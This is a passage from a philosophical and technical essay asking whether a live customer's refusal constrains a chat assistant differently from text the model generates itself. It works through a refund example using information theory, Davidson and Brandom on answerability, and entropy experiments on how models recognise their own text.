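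Douglas and colleagues argue that developers already reduce these delusions when they train a model further on its own outputs, as they do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They tested the idea on a small model and a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the settings of the other five changed. The model first learned from recorded games by experts who knew the full code. Their locks always opened, so it learned to predict that its own would too. The researchers then trained it on games it had played itself, with the failures marked as failures. The gap between the model's predicted probability that the lock would open and the true probability fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure. Its success at finding the code rose only from 16 to 17 per cent, so the extra training mostly taught it that its own moves were guesses. They left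 tests on full-scale language models to later work.

### What a live refusal adds

The refund case shows how much is at stake in a single reply. This time the offer stays at 40 dollars and the customers differ. Half of them are firm and refuse it with a probability of 0.9, and the other half are flexible and refuse it with a probability of 0.2. The numbers are invented. The assistant can't see which kind of customer it has, and overall it should expect a refusal 55 per cent of the time. When a live customer refuses,

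$$P(\text{firm}\mid\text{no})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2}=\frac{0.45}{0.55}\approx0.82$$

If she accepts, the probability that she is firm falls to 0.11. Information theory expresses the average value of her reply in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Before she replies, the assistant is one full bit short of knowing whether she is firm. It remains 0.68 bits short after a refusal and 0.50 after an acceptance, so her reply carries on average

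$$I=1-(0.55\times0.68+0.45\times0.50)\approx0.40\text{ bits}$$

The assistant could have worked out the 0.40 before making the offer. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025), a paper about how a model should choose questions to ask a user, uses the same kind of average because what a question reveals depends on an answer the user has not yet given. An assistant can list both of a customer's possible answers and calculate what each would imply, but it needs her reply to find out which one is true.

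Suppose the assistant's model writes "no" in the customer's turn. It draws the word from its own prediction, which gives a refusal a probability of 0.55 whoever the customer is. The refusal carries no information about her, so the probability that she is firm should stay at 0.5. A model that treats the refusal as evidence will raise that probability to 0.82. If the customer then writes in herself and accepts the 40 dollars, the probability that she is firm should be 0.11, but a model that has already counted the invented refusal will arrive at 0.36. It may keep treating an easy customer as a difficult one because of a refusal she never wrote.

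When a model writes both sides of a conversation, it also writes each reply to fit what it has already said, so its earlier words never have to fit a reply from someone else. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) describes the same effect in model-generated training data. To avoid it, the paper's experiment has a model write 32 tokens in the middle of a human text and then resumes the original text, which was not written to fit those tokens. A live customer has a similar effect, because the model does not write her reply. If the assistant assumes that her problem is a late delivery, its own continuation of her turn will probably go along with that, but she may answer that nothing was late.

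The recording and the second model are harder to classify. A recorded reply carries 0.40 bits on average about the customer who gave it and none about anyone who is in the chat now. What the second model's replies reveal depends on its context. If the testers privately told it to play a firm customer in half of the conversations and a flexible one in the rest, and it follows these instructions well, its replies carry 0.40 bits on average about the instruction. If it is a copy of the assistant's model with no private instructions, its "no" is drawn from the same probabilities that the assistant would have used and reveals nothing hidden. So a reply written by somebody else constrains the model only if the writer had access to something that the model lacked.

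A model's own choice can, however, be evidence about what another copy of it will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that are uncertain about themselves as well as about the world. Such an agent can learn from its own actions how similar agents, such as other systems built on the same base model, are likely to act. The paper's standard example is a game in which two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each agent scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as a pure intervention defects, while one that treats it as evidence about its copy cooperates, because it expects the copy to do the same. By the same reasoning, a refusal that the assistant's model writes in the user's turn could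 be some evidence about how a simulated customer running on that model will respond. This limits Ortega and colleagues' conclusion where the parties are alike, but it doesn't apply to a human customer, whose patience doesn't come from the assistant's weights.

### Improbable replies and informative ones

Surprise, as it is usually measured, doesn't explain why a live reply would constrain a model, because it depends only on the probability the model gave the reply, not on who wrote it. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* defines the surprisal of an event with probability $p$ as $-\log_2 p$ bits. The assistant gave a refusal a probability of 0.55, so "no" has a surprisal of 0.86 bits whether the customer writes it or the model samples it from its own prediction. The internal trace of how improbable the last token was, which Asvin G. and Lindsey found in models, therefore can't by itself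 distinguish a reply that adds information from one that doesn't.

A message from a live customer can also have high surprisal but carry little useful information. If a cat walks over her keyboard, the assistant receives a very improbable string of letters that doesn't indicate whether she will take 40 dollars. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes the same problem with a television that shows only static. Every pattern of dots is highly improbable, but the viewer soon stops learning anything from the patterns.

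Itti and Baldi, who devised the television example, proposed measuring how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. *Novelty or Surprise?* illustrates their measure with an observer who is choosing between two hypotheses. If both make the observation equally improbable, it has a high surprisal but does not change the observer's beliefs. In the refund example, a live "no" changes the assistant's probabilities by 0.32 bits on this measure and a live "yes" by 0.50, for an average of the 0.40 bits above. But because the measure covers only the size of the change, it is also 0.32 bits for a refusal that the model invented and mistook for the customer's. Anyone who uses it has to check separately that the change was justified.

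### How far observations influence actions

Information about the customer limits the assistant only if it affects what the assistant does. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure of this influence and calls it plasticity. The paper's definition concerns only behaviour, so a model with fixed weights can have high plasticity, even though researchers often use the word for a network's ability to keep learning.

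If $O_1,\dots,O_n$ are the observations that an agent receives and $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are its actions, each coming after the observation with the same number, the directed information from observations to actions is

$$I(O_{1:n}\to A_{1:n})=\sum_{i=1}^{n}I(O_{1:i};A_i\mid A_{1:i-1})$$

Each term is the number of bits by which knowing the observations so far reduces uncertainty about the next action, for someone who already knows all the earlier actions. The plasticity of an agent $\lambda$ is the largest value this reaches in any environment $e$ from a chosen set $\mathcal{E}$:

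$$\mathfrak{P}(\lambda,\mathcal{E})=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}I(O_{1:n}\to A_{1:n})$$

The full definition also allows the observations and the actions to come from different periods. In a single environment, an agent's plasticity is above zero exactly when its observations affect its action at some step. An agent whose actions depend only on its own past actions has zero plasticity. The runaway model is such an agent while it writes both the offer and the refusal, provided that everything it writes counts as its own action, however the text is labeled. Nothing reaches it from outside during that time, so its plasticity is zero.

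In the earlier example, the assistant starts to close the account after 80 per cent of refusals and never after an acceptance. With live customers who refuse 55 per cent of the time, the replies carry 0.59 bits about what the assistant does. With one fixed recording that always refuses, the figure is zero, even though the assistant starts to close the account in 80 per cent of the runs. Abel and colleagues point out that every environment without chance gives this result, which they admit may look puzzling. They explain that such an environment could not have gone any other way, so the agent never has a difference to respond to. This is a weakness of the measure, because a live customer who was certain to refuse would also score zero, although her refusal led the assistant to start closing the account.

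A tester who picks recordings at random from a pile in which 55 per cent are refusals brings the figure back to 0.59 bits. For a single reply, plasticity therefore doesn't distinguish a live customer from a well-mixed pile of recordings. They differ in how much the agent's actions influence its observations, which Abel and colleagues call empowerment. In the same earlier example, live customers refused 40 dollars far more often than 80, so the assistant's offer carries 0.40 bits of information about the reply. It carries none about the next line of a recording. Influence therefore runs both ways in a live conversation, but only from the recording to the assistant in a replay. Abel and colleagues prove that each party's plasticity equals the other's empowerment. In poker, for example, the influence of Alice's moves on Bob's play is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

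### Thermometers and dice

The main objection to this view is that it counts far too many things as constraints. A thermometer reading would count, because it comes from outside the model, depends on something the model can't see, and changes what the model writes next. A die would also count if an assistant rolled it to decide which customer to answer first. If a customer's refusal limits the assistant only in this way, the view seems to leave out what people mean when they say somebody stood up to them.

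The measures support the objection. Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light. In the room at one end, a fair coin decides whether the light is on, and in the room at the other end, the mouse controls it with a lever. The mouse's plasticity is greatest in the room with the coin. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, worked out how an agent would behave if it maximized its plasticity. In a small grid world with one orderly room and another in which every move led to a random square, their agent headed for the random room. By this standard, a customer who answered offers by tossing a coin could constrain an assistant more than one who thought them over.

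Defenders of the view can partly answer this by considering what the outside signal carries information about, which excludes the die but not the thermometer. The thermometer carries information about the temperature, while the die carries information only about how it landed. Similarly, a customer who replies according to a coin toss influences the assistant but reveals nothing about whether the offer was fair. The 0.40 bits in the refund example measure how much a reply reveals, not how much it influences the assistant.

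Defenders of this view can accept that a thermometer reading also constrains the model, because they set out to explain what makes a limit external, and the reading is external. The view explains why an assistant should respond to a customer's refusal but disregard one that its own model invented, a difference that the argument from identical transcripts left out. It doesn't claim to explain what is special about a person. On this view, a customer's refusal and a notice from the bank that her card has expired can limit the assistant in the same way. Her ability to demand a reason for the 40 dollars matters only if it changes what she writes or what the assistant does next.

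## The view that resistance requires someone to whom the speaker must answer

On this view, a limit on a speaker is external only if it comes from someone to whom the speaker is answerable. A speaker is answerable if it is open to correction by reasons and others can hold it to what it has said. A notice that a bank card has expired and a customer's refusal can both change what an assistant writes next, but the notice is not an external limit, because only the customer can tell the assistant that it is wrong and expect it to correct the mistake.

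This requires a customer who can object and insist on the 40 dollars the assistant offered her, and an assistant that an objection can correct and an offer can bind. A live customer can plainly do both, so most of the argument is about the assistant.

### An excuse and a reason

This view relies on a distinction that John McDowell drew in *Mind and World* (1994) between excusing a belief and justifying it. McDowell argued that a raw impact of the world on the senses, which owes nothing to a person's concepts, can only excuse a belief. He was objecting to some philosophers' view that knowledge rests on such impacts. If a tornado drops someone in a place from which she is banished, nobody can blame her for being there, but she still has no right to be there. Similarly, a person whose belief is only the effect of a raw impact is not at fault for having it, but she has no reason to think it true.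 McDowell concluded that experience can justify a belief only if it already presents things as being a certain way, for example that the parcel is open.

Suppose the customer answers the 40-dollar offer with "No, I paid 90 dollars and nothing arrived". She has corrected the assistant if it raises its offer because she paid 90 dollars and received nothing, but has merely pushed it if it does so only because higher offers tend to follow angry messages. Changing her message should show the difference. An assistant that she has merely pushed would raise its offer just as readily after an angry message with no good point, while one that is open to correction would respond to a calm message that makes a good point. Only experiments can establish which of these real models do.

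A description of the computation doesn't settle the matter. Nerve impulses cause a human clerk to raise her offer, but people still think she had a reason to raise it. McDowell's distinction supports only part of the view, because he thought the world could correct a believer without anyone else's help. For example, a courier's tracking page that shows the parcel still in a depot is a good reason to stop believing it arrived. Donald Davidson went further and argued that nobody could have the idea of being wrong without a second person.

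### A second person and the idea of being wrong

*Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig 2011) separates two arguments in Davidson's work. One begins with the claim that to believe something, such as that there is a coin in your pocket, you must understand that you could be mistaken about it. Davidson used an analogy to explain where that understanding could come from. A man who can't move from one spot can tell which direction an object lies in, but he needs a bearing from a second position to tell how far away it is. Davidson thought that a creature on its own would likewise be unable to give content to the difference between how things are and how it takes them to be. Another speaker provides the second position. If she says "rabbit" when you can see a hedgehog, you have to decide whether she uses the word differently or has made a mistake, which gives you a use for the idea of a mistake.

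Davidson's other argument is about what determines the object of a thought. He held that the thought "There's a cow" gets its content from whatever usually causes people to think it. But the causes form a long chain, from the events that produced the cow to the cow itself, the light it reflects and the stimulation of the eyes. Nothing in a single creature's reactions picks out one link. Davidson's solution, which he called triangulation, was to add a second creature that reacts both to the same thing and to the first creature's reactions. The thought is about whatever lies where the two creatures' causal chains cross.

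Ludwig thinks that one person can supply both positions. A walker thinks he sees a man standing on a hillside, goes closer, and finds a small withered tree. He has to give up a belief, and he can recognize that he was wrong without speaking to anybody. People also make sense of mistakes by creatures without language, such as a dog barking up a tree that the squirrel isn't in. And adding a second creature does not isolate a single cause. When two people gasp at the same moment of the television news, the screen, the signal, the studio and the distant event are all causes of both gasps.

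Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, defends Davidson by combining the two arguments. She points out that a thinker's surroundings leave open both how far away the relevant cause is and which aspect of it matters, since any group of causes has endless features in common. Nothing outside the thinker determines which feature makes something "the same again", so the thinker must help determine it. To do that, she must be able to distinguish what seems the same to her from what is the same. Verheggen argues that someone who had been alone all her life could not make this distinction, because in any disagreement with herself she would "always have the only say". Two speakers can disagree about something in front of them and settle the disagreement without relying on either one's word.

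Verheggen was replying to *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, in which Ludwig (2020) agrees that the combined argument is better placed to meet the standard objections. But he objects that it assumes that something that can be specified independently must determine what thoughts are about. Davidson supported this assumption partly by claiming that thought requires language, which is one of the argument's intended conclusions. Verheggen answers that philosophers should not treat meaning as a brute fact and give up on explaining it. She adds that Ludwig is wrong to compare a solitary creature with a pair purely from the outside, since only someone who considers the exchange from within can see what the second speaker contributes.

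Ludwig seems to be right that a person who already has thoughts can discover his own mistakes, because the walker doesn't decide whether he finds a man or a tree. Verheggen needs the stronger claim that a walker who had been alone all his life would have had no definite thoughts to be mistaken about. Her defence of the assumption behind this claim is mostly a recommendation about how to do philosophy.

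A weaker conclusion survives the objections and distinguishes some of the refund cases. Suppose the assistant tells the customer that her parcel arrived on Tuesday and she says it didn't. She can check her doorstep, and the assistant can check the courier's record. They disagree about the same parcel, and neither can settle the question by insisting. If the assistant's own model writes her side as well, that model alone determines whether the parcel came. A recorded customer can contradict the assistant but can't help it find out who is right. A second model can keep arguing about the parcel, but there is a fact to discover only if the testers have made one up, such as a delivery record that neither model can change.

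Even if Davidson's argument fully succeeded, it would not require a real interlocutor in every conversation. Verheggen concludes that a speaker must at some time have used some of her words with other people in this way, and a person who has done so can go on thinking alone. The requirement is therefore more about a model's past than about its current user. Pretraining doesn't seem to meet it, because a model that predicts a fixed text never settles a disagreement with anybody. Training on people's ratings comes a little closer, though their reactions usually reach the assistant through a reward model. Ludwig doubts that the past matters at all, since we find out which concepts someone has by looking at what he can do with them, not at how he got them. By that standard, we would test an assistant to find out whether it understands that it could be wrong.

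### What an offer commits the assistant to

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) treats answerability as part of the practice of making claims. In his account, someone who asserts something commits herself to it, allows others to rely on it, and takes on the responsibility of giving reasons for it if challenged. Each participant keeps score of what everyone has committed themselves to and what they are entitled to claim. Listeners often grant a speaker entitlement by default, until someone has grounds to challenge it. If she can't meet the challenge, she loses the entitlement, and others stop treating her claim as a reason for anything. That loss is already a sanction, although a community may add others, such as a fine.

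Brandom contrasts a speaker with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't treat the squawk as implying that the thing is coloured or as ruling out that it is green. It has therefore made no claim that anyone could ask it to defend. A thermometer makes no claims either, and it can't challenge anyone else's. On Brandom's account, then, a thermometer's readings may change what an assistant writes, but they can't oblige it to defend or withdraw a claim.

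When the refund assistant writes "I can refund you 40 dollars", the customer can hold the assistant to several commitments. The offer implies that her order qualifies for a refund, and it is incompatible with a later message that refunds are not available. She can also ask why the figure is 40. If the assistant says that this is the standard payment for a late delivery, she can answer that nothing was delivered, and the assistant then has to find another justification or change the offer.

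A second model could notice the same contradiction and make the same objection, and the assistant ought to accept the objection if it is sound. Even a recorded objection can be right if it fits what the assistant has just said. Correction by reasons therefore doesn't depend on the other party being live. The live customer differs in the other part of answerability, which is being held to what one has said. She is entitled to the money if the offer stands, and she can pursue it if nobody pays.

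She would probably pursue the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered an airline to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger could hold the airline to the chatbot's words, and Brandom's account leaves room for an institution to be the party whose score people keep.

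### Beliefs that the world can correct

An assistant can accept a correction only if there is something in it to correct, most obviously a belief. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a simple question-answering system has no beliefs in the full sense. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is to the south of Rwanda, then asks a chatbot the same question. Both answer Burundi. Bob knows that he is talking to Alice and that his answer will affect what she believes, and he could check it by looking it up or asking somebody who knows. The model has only produced a likely continuation. Shanahan adds that knowing which word usually comes next isn't the same as knowing a fact. For example, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact.

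Shanahan argues that the model lacks access to "any external reality against which its words might be measured", or to any other outside standard, such as agreement with other speakers. He applies this to the model itself and to simple chat systems built on it, but thinks that talk of belief becomes more reasonable when the larger system can check what it produces. Such a system might regularly consult a reliable source and update itself, or test its descriptions of a picture and learn not to repeat the false ones. He thinks a robot that acts in the world is also more like a person in this way. He is still cautious about such systems because they did not learn language by talking to people while sharing a world and activities with them.

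When Shanahan was writing, the systems that consulted outside sources were early ones such as Toolformer. A refund assistant today can easily have access to payment and delivery records. When the customer says she paid 90 dollars, it can look up the payment and change its offer if she is right. This meets much of Shanahan's condition, provided that the whole system, not the model inside it, has the belief. Her objection also counts toward meeting the condition, since another speaker's disagreement is one of the outside standards he lists.

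The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that nobody has a belief unless they can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A language model may seem unable to do this, because its weights don't change during a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that a model adapts to its context. They cite experiments in which GPT-2, an early language model, improved as it saw more examples in its prompt, much as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. They suggest that a model's weights store lasting representations that evidence doesn't affect, while its activity during a conversation contains temporary ones that evidence can change. If so, the customer can persuade the assistant that her parcel never arrived, though only for that conversation.

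Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that models represent the world is quite strong. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. They could then work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But most theories also require someone with beliefs and desires to have stable tendencies to act on them, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for such tendencies in models inconclusive. Coding agents divide a goal into steps, test their work and try something else when a plan fails, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. However, users set the goals, sessions usually begin with nothing carried over from earlier ones, and a small change in a prompt can lead to quite different behaviour.

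One reply they suggest to the problem of instability is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This may allow each agent to have stable beliefs, but an agent is then harder to hold answerable for what it said. If the agent that offered 40 dollars ceased to exist when the chat closed, a customer who returns the next day to claim the money is talking to a different agent. The new agent could learn of the offer from stored memory, but it would then be honouring another agent's promise, much as a clerk does when she takes over a colleague's case.

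### Speakers with something to lose

Birhane and McGann (2024) argue in *Large Models of What?* that a language model is a tool people use in conversation, not a participant in it, because it risks nothing when it produces text. Better records and a longer memory would not satisfy them. They write from the enactive approach in cognitive science, which explains minds through what living things do to keep themselves going. A living body is always breaking down and must act to prevent this. They think conversation is precarious in a similar way, because people's coordination with one another can always fail and each thing they say eases one tension and creates another. Even in a brief exchange in a shop, people can gain or lose standing with others.

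Birhane and McGann's main illustration is algospeak. Social media users write "unalive" instead of "dead" because automatic filters may remove or hide posts about death. Users invent the word because the subject matters to them and they want to keep discussing it. Birhane and McGann accept that a model can use such a word if a prompt introduces it, but they think it would be unlikely to invent one because it has no need to keep the conversation going.

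On this account, a refusal is resistance only if the speaker loses something by refusing. A live customer who writes "No, I am closing my account" gives up 40 dollars and an account she may have found useful, and she may have to spend an evening finding another company. A second model that writes the same sentence gives up nothing, however well it imitates her. This version of the view separates the live customer from even a perfect simulator, which neither the computation nor the information in her reply could do. But it also applies to the assistant's refusals. If the assistant declines to go above 40 dollars, it loses nothing when she leaves. The company may lose a customer, so any resistance she meets comes from the company.

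Some of their evidence is out of date. They describe models that rarely ask for clarification, and they reproduce a ChatGPT conversation from April 2023 in which the replies stop following the discussion. Researchers have since developed methods for choosing which question a model should ask a user. However, the argument from stakes does not depend on these failures, because a model that asked excellent questions would still have nothing to lose.

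The argument is weaker on why correction should require having something to lose. A clerk in the last hour of his last day, who will never see his customer or employer again, has almost nothing to lose in a conversation with the customer. If she shows him that he has misread her invoice, she has still corrected him, and he can recognise it. Birhane and McGann could reply that he learned what invoices and fairness are through a life in which such things mattered to him. This is plausible, but it makes having something to lose a condition for becoming a speaker, as contact with other people was in Davidson's argument. It no longer explains what is missing from a particular exchange.

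Developers could try to give an assistant something to lose, such as a budget that shrinks whenever a customer leaves, and shut it down when the budget reaches zero. This would probably not meet the enactive account's requirement. A living thing must keep repairing the processes that make it up or die, whereas the assistant would stop because of a rule that somebody else wrote and could delete.

### What a customer owes an assistant

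Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from ethics. He starts with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in a conversation normally say what its shared purpose requires. Almotahari argues that this takes discursive respect, which is a disposition to give the other person's aim in the conversation its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. He also holds that people in a cooperative activity owe this respect to anyone who shows it to them, because otherwise they would benefit from the other's effort without doing their share. In his example, a man at a train station asks a stranger whether she needs help finding something. When she starts to explain, he says he was just curious and wishes her luck. He has been rude, and he has also shown that he doesn't know how to hold a conversation.

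His argument about language models runs roughly as follows:

1. In a cooperative conversation, anyone who has discursive respect for you is owed the same respect by you.
2. Nobody owes this respect to present language models. If you close the window while a model is in the middle of an answer, you have nothing to apologise for.
3. So present language models do not have discursive respect for the people who use them.
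4. Cooperative speech requires discursive respect, and making assertions requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
5. So present language models cannot make assertions.

Almotahari uses "assertion" to mean passing on knowledge by giving one's word as part of a joint inquiry. He allows that people can learn things from a model, perhaps as they learn the time from a reliable clock. But he suggests that models lack the vulnerability that cooperation requires. Disrespect can make a person feel small or threaten her idea of who she is, and severe disrespect can harm her. He thinks current models can't suffer in this way. If a future model could, his reasoning would support the claim that it was able to cooperate.

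Most people would probably agree that they needn't apologise for closing the chat window, but it is less clear that this shows anything about how the model treats them. Almotahari makes an exception for conversations with very young children, where the adult makes most of the effort and it isn't unfair that the child does not reciprocate. Assistants may be another exception. If an assistant took proper account of a customer's aims but nothing she did could make it worse off, she would not be taking advantage of it by walking away. It could then have the disposition Almotahari describes without her owing it anything. He would answer that a disposition counts as discursive respect only if it obliges the other person to return it. The disagreement is then partly about how to use the term.

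The argument is also about what the customer owes the assistant, whereas her complaint is about what she is owed. She can leave in the middle of its sentence without wronging it. If the assistant asks about her problem and then ends the chat as soon as she has explained it, she has a grievance much like the stranger's at the station, and she will take it up with the company. Even if Almotahari is right that the assistant asserted nothing when it wrote "I can refund you 40 dollars", the company can't refuse to pay her on that ground.

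### Arguments from what models lack

Several of these arguments rest on the premise that models lack something a speaker must have, such as a body or anything to lose. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this a "game of lacks" and discuss eight versions of it, including the claims that ChatGPT lacks a concept of truth, that it isn't embodied and that nothing is better or worse for it. A defender of the model can deny either that it lacks the thing or that a speaker needs it. Cappelen and Dever also argue in the opposite direction, from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, to conclusions about what understanding requires. If it understands, it must already meet any real requirement. Someone who saw the refund assistant write "You're right, you paid 90 dollars, so 40 isn't enough" could argue in the same way that it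 had accepted a correction.

Cappelen and Dever also warn against treating poor performance as proof that a capacity is missing. Children sometimes refuse to defend what they have said, or wander off mid-conversation, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. An assistant that gives in to a bad objection may therefore just be a poor judge of objections, and a good one might still correct it.

Cappelen and Dever's opponents will say that the supposed observation is what is in dispute, and that people have observed only the assistant producing a suitable sentence. But even if Cappelen and Dever are right about models' minds, they have not shown that models are answerable to anyone, because being answerable depends partly on one's social position. An absolute monarch may understand his subjects' complaints without having to answer to any subject. An assistant with its own beliefs and desires could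 be in the same position if customers had no way to hold it to its offers.

The same is true of meaning. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), Anders Søgaard compares five positions on whether language models and chatbots have meaning. They differ over whether these systems grasp how words imply one another, whether their words refer to things, and what would make them refer. He argues for a sixth position, that language models and chatbots both grasp these implications and use words that refer. If he is right, "40 dollars" in the assistant's offer refers to a sum of money, and the offer implies that she can have more than 30. That doesn't settle whether the assistant owes anyone the money, since a printed voucher also has meaning, but the shop has to honour it.

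### Conditions that developers could build in

Developers could meet some of these conditions with present systems. Others depend on what kind of thing the assistant is.

| Condition | What it requires in the live refund case | Could a present system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | The assistant changes its offer because the customer paid 90 dollars, not because she is angry | Yes, if its replies follow the merits of objections, which testers can check |
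| Answering to a shared world | Both parties can find out whether the parcel arrived | Yes, with access to delivery and payment records |
| Keeping commitments | The 40-dollar offer still stands when she returns the next day | Yes, if the software stores offers and blocks actions that contradict them |
| Facing sanctions | A broken offer has consequences for whoever made it | Partly. The company can pay, and can let the assistant approve less |
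| Having something to lose | The outcome matters to the assistant's own survival | No, on Birhane and McGann's account |
| Being open to harm from disrespect | The customer could wrong the assistant by walking away | No, on Almotahari's account |

An offer that exists only in the context may disappear, or the model may contradict it. A separate program could record each offer with the order it concerns, load it whenever that customer returns, and stop the assistant from closing the case until somebody has paid or the customer has released the company from the offer. The customer could then rely on the assistant's word more safely than on a forgetful clerk's. One could still fairly ask whether the assistant or the program had kept the promise, but people also use diaries and contracts to help them keep promises.

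Sanctions are harder to classify. Suppose that after three broken offers the company lowers the largest refund the assistant may approve from 100 dollars to 20. In Brandom's terms this could be a real sanction, since the assistant's word now carries less authority. But taking a faulty weighing scale out of use does not punish the scale. Most people expect a sanction to be something its target would rather avoid, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether an assistant has preferences in that sense.

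The two conditions that present systems fail would require different changes. To meet Birhane and McGann's, a system would have to be much more like a living thing, which maintains itself and could fall apart. Almotahari's requires a system that disrespect could harm, but he does not say that it would have to be alive. Cappelen and Dever would dispute Almotahari's starting point, that nothing is better or worse for ChatGPT, which is one of the eight claims they reject.

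Every condition that developers can build in can be triggered without a live customer. Testers can use a second model to check that an assistant keeps its offers and gives way to good objections, and an assistant that passes should respond the same way to a live customer who writes the same things. A live customer also has a claim to the money, which she can take to a manager or a court. If she wins, the company may retrain the assistant or rewrite its instructions, and her refusal would then limit what the assistant says to other people.

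## Whether models distinguish outside text from their own

An assistant needs some way to tell a customer's refusal from one its own model wrote if it is to treat the first as evidence and ignore the second. The difference has to be in the context, because identical contexts produce identical internal states. Researchers have measured models' certainty as they read a text, asked models whether they wrote it, and moved the same mistake from one speaker's turn to the other's to see when a model corrects it.

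None of these experiments varied whether the user was a live person. The user's turns contained fixed questions, mistakes that researchers had inserted, or messages from another model. Even an assistant that always recognised its own text could distinguish only one of the four refund cases from the others. It could disregard the refusal its own model wrote, but the live customer's refusal and the recorded one would both count as outside text.

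### Label, style and origin

A model is sensitive to a passage's label if it responds differently when "No, I am closing my account" is moved from the user's turn to the assistant's. It is sensitive to style if it responds differently when a refusal is worded as the model itself would word it. It would be sensitive to origin if its response depended on who actually wrote the line, even when the label and style both suggested a different author.

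In an ordinary chat, the role label, style and source of a message all match, since a customer's message is under the user label, sounds like a customer and came from one. They stop matching when a developer prefills the assistant's turn, when a customer pastes the assistant's earlier message into her own, or when a model continues past the end of its turn and writes the customer's part. An experiment that varies only one of the three can't establish anything about the other two.

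Origin is the hardest to detect because a model has no memory of writing a text apart from the context. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, therefore describes self-recognition as "amnesic authorship attribution", which relies on regularities in the wording and not on recall. It compares this to people who can tell, years later, that a painting is their own and not Van Gogh's. A good enough imitation would presumably fool such a painter, and it should fool a model too.

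### How certain a model is while it reads

Asvin G. and Lindsey avoided asking models anything. They measured entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers. That is roughly the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99.7 and 0.3 per cent. On ordinary web text, the median was 1.74 nats, slightly less than the entropy of a choice among six equally likely tokens.

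The web text also differed from the answers in subject and format, and it had no role labels, so this contrast is weak evidence about authorship. A better test used five post-trained models from different developers. Each model answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and was then given all five models' answers in the assistant's turn. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers had just been easier to predict, the other four models should also have had their lowest entropy on them.

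Asvin G. and Lindsey also gave Llama the same answers in the user's turn and without any labels. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the assistant's label lowered it further regardless of who wrote the text. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on all five sets of answers. Those sets included answers by the post-trained Llama but none by the base model, so this result alone doesn't show how a base model treats its own writing.

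They filled that gap with OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters and a version available from each stage of training. The base model's predictions were no more certain on its own text than on other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, they were more certain on its own text in the assistant's turn but less certain on it elsewhere. After the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, they were more certain on its own text in every format. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards increased the difference. The difference in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was also larger in bigger models. It was close to zero in models with about two billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

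The effect is surprising this early because the first two stages train on text that the model didn't produce during that training. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the effect may reinforce itself. Training only on assistant turns makes the model more confident there, so its own tokens become less surprising, which makes it more confident still.

Ortega and colleagues wanted a model to stop counting its own actions as evidence, and this is not yet that ability. Their deluded player also became more certain after its own choice. Low entropy on its own text could mean that a model is carrying out a plan or that it is relying too heavily on what it has already said, and the measure can't distinguish the two.

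### Predictable text

Part of the effect comes from surprise. When a model samples from its own probabilities, the average surprisal of its tokens equals its entropy. Somebody else's text usually contains more tokens that the model thought unlikely. To find out how much this matters, Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the context fixed, added a single token from a chosen place in the model's ranking, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. Write $H$ for the entropy before the added token, $S$ for the token's surprisal and $H'$ for the entropy after it. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

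$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

If the entropy is 1 nat and the added token had a probability of 20 per cent, its surprisal is 1.61 nats, so the fraction on the right is 0.61. If the probability was 50 per cent, the fraction is −0.31. The slope $a$ was similar for the base model on web text and for the post-trained model both on web text and in a chat. The constant $\beta$ was near zero outside the chat format but strongly negative inside it, so in a chat the model becomes more certain even after a token whose surprisal equals the entropy.

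Directly altering the model's internal trace of surprise changed entropy by about as much as expected. The model also has a trace of its own entropy, but shifting that trace across nearly its whole range changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats.

Much of the apparent self-recognition therefore looks like a response to text that is predictable to the model, which includes most of its own writing and some of what people write.

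### Whether the words fit the plan

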